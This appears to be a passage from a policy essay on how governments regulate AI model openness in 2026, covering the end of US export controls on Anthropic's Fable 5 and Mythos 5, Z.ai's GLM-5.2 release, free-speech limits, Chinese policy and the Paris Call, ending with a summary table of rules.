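The best argument for the government, which Loveless explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that officials who feared a dangerous export could reasonably stop it first and settle the technical dispute later. That would justify a short emergency order better than a long one with no published standard for lifting it.

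#### How the suspension ended

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for testing. These commitments were formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown that it could shut down the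 company's main product overnight.

The government also used informal pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A request like this can keep a model from the public without creating a rule that anyone can challenge in court.

#### The release of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in two stages during the suspension, so reports give different dates. Paying subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June, and the weights followed on 16 June under the MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). NVIDIA (2026) also gives 16 June for the release on Hugging Face. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* places the release one day after the American order, which is correct only for the subscriber release.

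The weights came out four days after the order. The research firm SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as advertising "no regional limits". This doesn't show that Z.ai was responding to the order, since a developer normally has to begin training a model of that size long before its release.

Foreign customers who had lost Fable could now download GLM-5.2, a capable alternative. It was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it did not replace Mythos 5. Restricting a single model can delay the spread of an ability that no other model has. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the ability that prompted the order was already common, and Kimi K2.7 had it too, so the order greatly harmed customers while doing very little to limit attackers.

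The order could work quickly only because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, which software lacks. A hosted model does have one, unlike a model whose weights are public. Supporters of closed models can cite this control as a safety advantage, but for the same reason a foreign hospital might prefer a model that the US government can't switch off.

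### Free speech and limits on publication

American export rules generally do not cover software and information that anyone can obtain, partly because the First Amendment protects free speech. The government therefore has much more power over a company that sends a secret file to a foreign customer than over one that publishes the file.

A ban on publishing a training method would be especially hard to defend, because courts presume that orders blocking publication in advance are unconstitutional. They have made exceptions, as in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

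In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. How far that reasoning extends to weights is unsettled. One reason to protect them is that researchers learn from weights and share them as part of their work, which resembles publishing a scientific result. But nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, and most people download weights to run the model. Courts also allow more regulation of what software does than of the ideas it expresses.

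Free-speech law also limits what governments can make companies publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. xAI has made similar arguments against California's law on training data, and claims that the law takes its trade secrets. Laws that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as a test score, are easier to defend than laws that require them to give opinions on a disputed subject. SB 53 may require both facts and opinions, because a company has to report results and explain how it judges catastrophic risk.

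### China and the Paris Call

China encourages developers to release open models. Its State Council, the national cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees see this as an attempt, supported by state investment and subsidised computing power, to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Chinese officials present open source as a way to share the benefits of AI, particularly with poorer countries. China could have both motives, and publishing weights would serve either.

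The policy could change as Chinese models improve. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

China encourages open models but has strict rules for AI services. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must explain their training data and algorithms to regulators on request, and many must also pass a security assessment. A developer can therefore publish its weights while disclosing parts of its method only to the Chinese government.

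An international declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 puts more emphasis on findings. France's Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, although early reports counted six countries and ten companies. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google, Meta and Z.ai are not on the list.

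The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers also promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. On weights, they only acknowledge the danger that people will remove safeguards and the need to address it without losing the benefits of open development.

A common format would make it easier to compare companies' tests, which they now run under very different conditions. But the declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and each signatory can decide what is too sensitive to publish. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

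### Whether governments focus too much on weights

Critics say governments treat openness as a question about weights alone, which is fair of many policies that encourage or restrict release but much less true of laws that require disclosure. The NTIA report, the withdrawn export rule and the House report all focus on weights, and the Action Plan's section on open models mentions little else. Among the disclosure laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover findings, while the EU and California's AB 2013 make developers publish information about data.

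The largest gap in these rules concerns methods. European and Chinese regulators can ask a developer how it trained a model, but this neither informs the public nor controls what the developer publishes. None of these governments' rules on model release clearly requires a developer to assess a paper on a dangerous technique before publishing it, and neither do the companies' own frameworks.

One defence of the focus on weights is that a law has to identify what it covers. Weights are a file, so officials can check whether a company has published it and compare two copies number by number. A method is much harder to identify. Rozenshtein, who helped write the list of eight components in *Untangling AI Openness*, still calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

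This is a good reason to begin with weights, but they can be hard to identify. Once people have fine-tuned, compressed and renamed a model, a company may not know that the product it bought contains Chinese weights. The June order also shows that controlling the weights does not determine who may use a model, since Anthropic's weights never left its servers.

Governments can also regulate methods without banning papers or disclosing trade secrets. They could require developers to assess especially dangerous techniques before publication and report the results privately. Officials would have to define "dangerous" narrowly. Otherwise, researchers would need permission for ordinary work, and American courts would probably object.

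| Rule or policy | Component | Effect | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Data, documentation | Requires a public data summary and other disclosures | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | In force |
| EU open-source exemption | Weights, architecture, information on use | Encourages release by removing two duties | Available to developers of models without systemic risk | In force |
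| EU systemic-risk duties | Findings, security of weights | Requires testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Developers of the most capable models | In force |
| California SB 53 | Findings, safety rules | Requires publication, with redactions | Mainly large frontier developers | In force |
| California AB 2013 | Data | Requires a public summary | Developers offering generative AI to Californians | In force since January 2026, challenged by xAI |
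| New York RAISE Act | Findings, safety rules | Requires publication, with redactions | Large frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Weights | Advised monitoring instead of restrictions | Nobody | Historical advice |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights | Would have restricted export | Exporters of the most capable closed models | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
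| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Weights, research data | Encourages release | Guides federal agencies | Policy, not law |
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Early access, classified findings | Encourages developers to give the government access | Federal agencies; voluntary for developers | In force |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use of two hosted models | Restricted access by foreign nationals | Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
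| House report, November 2026 | Chinese open weights | Recommends limits on use and support for American models | Nobody | Recommendations only |
| Chinese open-source policy | Weights, code | Encourages release | Guides state bodies | Current policy |
| Chinese rules on AI services | Data, methods | Requires disclosure to regulators on request | Companies serving the Chinese public | In force |
| Paris Call | Findings | Promises publication of non-sensitive results | Signatories, without legal force | Signed on 9 November 2026 |
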